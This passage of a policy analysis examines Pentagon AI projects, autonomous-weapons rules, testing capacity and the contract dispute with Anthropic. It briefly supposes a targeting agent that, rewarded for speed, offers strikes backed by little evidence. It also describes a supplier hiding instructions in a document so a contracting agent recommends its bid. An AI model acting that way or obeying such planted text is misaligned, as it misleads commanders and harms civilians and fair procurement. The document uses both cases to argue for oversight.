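That calculation leaves out checking, which Michael does not mention. Checking a report with 300 factual claims would take 25 hours at five minutes per claim. That would bring the total to 30 hours instead of five, still 85 per cent less than before. So the case for using AI still holds if somebody checks the report carefully. Glassman's team might not, because it turned to AI when it was short of people. Congress uses these reports to oversee the department, so a wrong figure could affect a vote on funding.

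CDAO makes the broader claim that staff have cut many tasks "from months to days". In the same announcement, it credits GAMECHANGER, a search engine that was running before it moved to GenAI.mil, with cutting research from months to hours. Some of the savings on policy research would therefore have happened without GenAI.mil.

Glassman admits that there may never be "cold, hard metrics" for all the gains, and compares the task to measuring what offices gained by replacing typewriters with Microsoft Word. Nobody can add up every minute saved across three million people, but the department can find out whether the tool helps with common jobs without a total. A blind comparison of 200 contracting officers writing similar statements of work, half of them with GenAI.mil, would be enough.

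The waiting list for training would make another experiment easy to run. If CDAO admitted people by lottery, then three months later it could compare those who got a place with those still waiting. It could measure how often each group used the site, how long they took to do a standard task, and how many planted errors they caught in an AI draft.

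## Testing, human control and the case for speed: evidence from law and outside review

In his Department of War memo, Hegseth argues that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means how closely a system does what people want. A badly aligned targeting agent might offer commanders strikes backed by little evidence because its developers had rewarded it for producing options quickly. Hegseth does not define the word, and elsewhere in the memo he uses "aligned" to mean agreeing with a policy, so he may have meant partly that staff should stop waiting for every office to agree. Either way, he is asking staff to accept more mistakes in return for less delay.

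Hegseth applies the same sentence to both GenAI.mil and Swarm Forge, but whether that is a good trade depends on the project. A clerk who gets a poor summary from GenAI.mil can read the original and write a better one, while nobody can undo a strike by a Swarm Forge drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank.

### The case for speed

In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande use the war in Ukraine to argue for speed. Drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and hitting one target with one small drone can take three to six people. Most drones depend on a radio link to their operator, so jamming can make them crash or drift away. An army that waits for perfect autonomous software will keep losing drones and tying up crews.

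They also argue that armies learn what they need by using equipment. Ukrainian volunteers began Delta, the country's battle-management software, in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. They added video, secure messaging and ways to tell friendly drones from hostile ones as troops asked for them. A planning office could hardly have listed these requirements in 2016. Delta now helps to manage around 400 types of drone.

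Bondar and Mande overstate how far ahead Russia is. They write near the end that it is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", but earlier they say that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, with a drone called the V2U. Russia's advantage is therefore that it learns from every flight. The United States could start catching up without buying an unfinished weapon. Bondar and Mande recommend that the military do this by experimenting with autonomy now, in its own training and exercises, and by systematically evaluating the software after each mission. Their argument supports holding more Crucibles but not skipping tests.

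The speed at which commercial AI changes gives Hegseth a second reason to hurry. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that an AI policy can be out of date six months after someone writes it. Test results can go out of date too. If approval takes six months and the supplier replaces its model after four, troops will never use the approved model, or will use it only because the better version is still awaiting approval. But a new model can be better on average and worse at one job, such as reading Persian place names, and the department can find that out only by testing it.

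Delay could also lead to deaths. An article in *War on the Rocks* points out that US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, which makes autonomous weapons more important. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites a 2018 US government paper arguing that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately, with less danger to civilians. If that is right, delaying such a weapon by a year means a year of less accurate strikes, but someone has to measure its accuracy first.

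### The critics and the department's replies

Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) objects that the memo never mentions the ethical use of AI and treats responsible AI with suspicion. Hegseth does discuss "Responsible AI", under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism", but he uses the passage to ban ideological tuning and demand models without usage restrictions.

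Hegseth's memo leaves out the five AI principles that the department adopted in February 2020, during Trump's first term. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Two bear directly on the argument about speed. "Reliable" means that the department tests a system for its defined uses throughout its life, and "governable" means that people can switch it off if it misbehaves. Hegseth does not cancel the principles, but he tells CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo, so an official who wants to drop a principle could cite that order.

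The critics also say that he treats testing as an obstacle. His wording is ambiguous. He wants to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing, testing, certification and hiring. Taken literally, this means removing whatever gets in the way of testing, such as a shortage of ranges, which fits his statement in his SpaceX speech that obstacles in testing were operational risks. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation", which implies that the earlier items inhibit it too. A project leader in a hurry could easily conclude that testing is itself a blocker.

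Elise Annett and James Giordano, writing for INSS eleven days after Hegseth signed the memo, support the military's use of AI but worry about how competition affects the people who run it. They think pressure to adopt AI quickly can make an institution less willing to evaluate it thoroughly or to change course. They want military doctrine to specify where AI may inform or speed up a decision, and to keep the commander responsible for the result.

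Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, makes a more practical objection, which is hard for Hegseth to dismiss as idealism because it concerns military power. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he wrote to Hegseth on 12 June that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by closing its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy could deliberately cause such an incident by tricking a weapon that the department had fielded too quickly. If China fed false signals to an American drone and it struck a fishing village in the Philippines, the US could lose the use of Philippine bases, which would set back the American position far more than a few extra months of testing.

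A defence official told NOTUS that the military obeys all US laws and its own policies, and keeps a human "always in the loop" for important operational decisions. The official added that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. The official thus explained who would be to blame after a bad strike, but did not answer Gallego's question about what the department is doing to prevent one. Gallego had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him, but his 26 June deadline had probably not passed.

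Michael Horowitz, who worked on the department's autonomous weapons policy under Biden, is less worried than Gallego. He trusts the military to want reliable weapons, since troops will not use a drone that might attack them. He would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force.

On 5 June, Trump signed *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also known as NSPM-11, which replaces a Biden-era memorandum and directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, accuses the administration of removing guardrails and paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

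Yet Trump also requires "rigorous" testing and says that AI must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. He defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to what researchers mean by alignment. He made steerability a condition of using AI at all five months after Hegseth said that imperfect alignment was the smaller risk. The department was supposed to send the White House standard testing methods by 3 October. If they are good, they could help the seven projects more than the general language in either memo.

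### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Defense Department's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in 2012 when he was deputy defense secretary. The department's latest public revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), made the directive longer and added a flowchart but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that a person has chosen. A missile that steers itself towards a ship an officer has chosen is semi-autonomous, while one that searches a stretch of sea and attacks whichever warship it finds is autonomous.

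Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that people decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but don't have to control it by hand or approve each target. The officer who sends the missile into the stretch of sea would exercise judgment by checking that no civilian ships are there, setting a time limit and knowing how often the missile misidentifies a tanker as a destroyer. The government has said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, since a weapon that shoots down incoming rockets leaves less time for thought than one that attacks a bridge.

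The more demanding rules concern testing and approval. The weapon has to work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. If it cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions. Three senior officials must usually approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before troops receive it.

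Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest public version. A 2023 law requires the secretary to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The committees could therefore know about a revision the public has not seen.

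### Swarm Forge and Agent Network under the directive

Officials have described the human role in at least four ways, and the differences matter more than they may seem to.

| Where the wording appears | Wording | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Decide on the use of the weapon, but not necessarily on each target |
| CDAO's call for Swarm Forge | "Meaningful human command", with "minimal operator intervention" | Not stated |
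| Launch of Agent Network | The software "does not autonomously select or strike targets" | Make every decision |
| The official's reply to NOTUS | A human "always in the loop" | In the usual meaning, choose each target or group of targets |

The official's reply describes a stricter policy than the directive, which allows weapons to choose targets without a person in the loop. War on the Rocks argues that talk of a "loop" is misleading because it implies constant supervision, which many ordinary weapons do not have. An artillery crew, for example, cannot call back a shell. Defense One presents a fifth phrase, "meaningful human control", as the department's existing preference. That phrase is common in international debates, but the directive does not use it.

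The scrutiny a Swarm Forge swarm gets depends on how the directive classifies it. Auterion says the operator in the January trial authorised the strikes, so that swarm was probably semi-autonomous and would not have needed senior approval. In March CDAO asked for swarms that could complete a strike mission by themselves. If such a swarm finds and attacks a tank that nobody has picked out, it is autonomous under the directive. It would still be autonomous if the operator could switch to approving each target, because the directive's definition includes weapons that have both modes.

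The rules are looser for defence. A swarm that protects a staffed base by ramming incoming drones can skip the senior review if a person supervises it and it attacks only objects. Drones that only relay radio messages are unarmed, so the directive does not apply to them. CDAO asked for all three kinds of swarm in one call, and the defensive and unarmed ones should be the easiest to deliver within 90 days.

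Frequent updates could also require new senior reviews of the attack swarms. A new review is necessary if a change to the algorithms, the types of target or the place of use takes the weapon outside what officials approved. Moving a swarm from a Florida range to a Pacific island, or training it to recognise landing craft as well as tanks, could easily do that. CDAO could save time by asking for approval of more uses at the start, but it would then have to test the swarm for all of them.

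Emil Michael is one of the three officials who approve development. The other two, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, do not answer to him. Michael also oversees CDAO, which runs Swarm Forge, and he set up the board that removes barriers for the project. He has no vote on whether a finished weapon goes to troops. The department says little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop, and it has not announced a review of any Swarm Forge weapon.

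Agent Network may fall outside the directive, because the rules cover weapon systems and the network is software that advises people. In the CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande argue that the decision to strike really happens in the software that selects targets and directs weapons. They propose extending the directive to any agent whose actions can lead to a death. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also wants the definitions updated, and warns that people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

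Their proposal would bring Agent Network under the testing rules even while commanders make every decision. That seems sensible, since a tired commander could accept a wrong option that kills people. But the criterion "can lead to a death" is so broad that it could include an office agent that orders ammunition, and three senior officials don't have time to review thousands of office agents. A narrower rule for software that identifies or ranks targets would cover the dangerous cases with far less work.

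### What the department can and cannot waive

Some of the limits on the seven projects are much easier to remove than others.

| Limit | Who can lift it |
|---|---|
| The Constitution and acts of Congress | Nobody in the department |
| Trump's testing requirements in NSPM-11 | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 | The department's leaders, who must tell Congress |
| The 2020 ethical principles | The defense secretary |
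| An AI company's restrictions on military use | The company, under pressure from the department's contract terms |

The Barrier Removal Board can waive only requirements that Congress did not write into law. The directive is departmental policy, so the memo's wording seems to let the board waive it. However, the directive itself allows the deputy secretary to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. The board could perhaps speed up a waiver request, but the department would still have to notify Congress if the waiver were granted. Another law requires an annual report to congressional committees, until the end of 2029, on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

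The 2026 act also applies to the office tools. It requires an AI security policy that covers data leaks, supply chain tampering and hostile prompts, and agents on GenAI.mil are exposed to several of these threats. For example, a supplier could send a contracting officer a document with hidden instructions for the agent to recommend that supplier's bid. Congress also ordered sandboxes, separate test environments for AI where staff could try such an attack safely.

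Congress had already required the department to address ethics, which Defense One says Hegseth left out. Under the act, the department's new AI assessment team must write test standards and, as Courtney notes, "principles for the ethical use of AI". Hegseth can rewrite the 2020 principles, but he needs Congress's agreement to drop ethical principles altogether.

Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027, finished on 10 June, would go further by turning the directive's review process into law. A future secretary could then no longer abolish the process alone, and the board could not waive it. The draft also makes "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and stop it, and the weapon would have to record which targets it chose and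 why.

Those records would be especially useful for Swarm Forge, where the same order can produce a different flight each time. If a swarm hit the wrong vehicle, investigators could see whether its software had misread an image or an operator had lowered the confidence threshold. The committee also wants a central database of failures and near misses, a method aviation has used successfully for decades, so that units can learn from one another.

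The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee still urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology and largely supports its work on AI agents. The House committee's version, approved five days earlier, asks for another update to the directive and leaves more of the detail to the department. Liang wrote that summer that the Senate's rules faced an uncertain path through Congress. They were still proposals at that point and did not limit the projects.

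### Who does the testing

Testing rules have little effect without enough staff to carry them out. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently judges whether the department's weapons work under realistic combat conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45. The department then proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, according to Liang. The Senate committee would have the same office check autonomous weapons against the new legal standards.

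Small projects may escape the office's oversight even when it is fully staffed. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for major acquisition programmes and for others that it chooses to oversee. Swarm Forge may well be too small to count as major, so the office would have to choose to oversee it. With half its former staff, it has good reason to limit how many programmes it adds.

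The military services and Special Operations Command must test their own autonomous weapons in any case. CDAO runs Swarm Forge, and the directive also makes it responsible for guidance on testing AI in weapons. It makes sense to involve CDAO's engineers, who probably understand swarms better than anyone else in the department, but the office has promised finished swarms in 90 days and so has an interest in tests that take less time than that. Its methods for judging AI's safety and reliability were also still unfinished in April.

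Showing that a weapon rarely makes mistakes can take hundreds of trials. A swarm that picks the wrong target in 1 per cent of attacks would still have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trial attacks without a mistake, so testers need roughly 300 error-free trials to be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. The directive requires further testing after changes to a weapon. If a new AI model arrives every 30 days, repeating all 300 trials each time would mean ten a day. Drone Dominance's second Gauntlet, with 1,858 sorties, shows that the department can conduct many flights, but those covered 23 kinds of drone, an average of about 81 flights each.

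Simulation can reduce the number of live flights, and testers don't need to repeat every test after a small change. If a company updates only the operator's map display, a few checks may be enough. A new recognition model needs more testing because any of its answers could change. Errors in this component are also the most likely to kill someone. The fastest safe method may be to freeze the recognition software for six months at a time and update the rest freely, but the freeze would break Hegseth's 30-day rule.

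Outside auditors have mostly examined the system around the projects. Courtney cites a 2023 GAO finding that the department had no common guidance on how its components should buy AI, and he concludes that the resulting gaps persist. He recommends that suppliers provide an "AI Bill of Materials", a list of what went into a system, and that operational tests include deliberate attacks on it. With such a list, CDAO could find within an afternoon every swarm and agent that uses a faulty model. Michael cannot force a service to pay for better tests, because his power over budgets is limited, as GAO found in 2026. Neither GAO finding is an assessment of any of the seven projects.

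Congress has so far relied mainly on hearings, required reports and letters such as Gallego's. He asked, among other things, whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group employs anyone whose job is to reduce civilian harm. A yes or no answer would be informative without revealing anything to an enemy.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

AI companies usually set rules on what customers may do with their models. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause, due in all the department's AI contracts by July, removes those rules for military customers as long as the use is legal. His supporters can reasonably argue that elected leaders and Congress, not a company's managers, should decide how the country fights. An army also cannot depend on software that its supplier might switch off during a war. Trump addressed that concern in NSPM-11 by telling agencies to make sure no company can disable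 or significantly alter an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, refused the new terms because it wanted to keep its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March 2026 the department responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which means officials consider its products a danger to military systems.

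In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

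The "any lawful use" clause matters most for autonomous weapons because no US law bans them. A company that accepts the clause cannot keep its model out of such weapons by contract and has to rely on Directive 3000.09, which the department can rewrite. The Constitution and federal law already forbid some of the surveillance Anthropic feared, but not necessarily all of it. For example, the department could lawfully buy some kinds of personal data and use a model to combine them.

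It is less clear what the clause means for a model's own behaviour. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a model might refuse to help plan a strike even though its developer's contract allows that use. Hegseth wants models "free from usage policy constraints", which could refer only to the written terms or to trained refusals as well. Removing a refusal takes further training, which can change the model's other answers, so the department would need to test the military version separately from the public one.

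The immediate effect on the seven projects is a shorter list of suppliers. Claude, for example, is absent from GenAI.mil. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including contracts on which those companies are subcontractors. Palantir or Lumbra could therefore jeopardize their contracts by building a banned company's model into Agent Network. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year for urgent operations or testing, but must report each one to the White House.

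NOTUS writes that Claude was already part of the military's targeting work and reportedly helped to organise the first day's strikes on Iran. If Claude is replaced, engineers have to rewrite the instructions they tuned for it, and analysts have to learn which mistakes the new model tends to make. Lumbra's platform, which can mix models from several companies, should make the technical change easier, but testers would still have to check the new model's targeting advice from the beginning.
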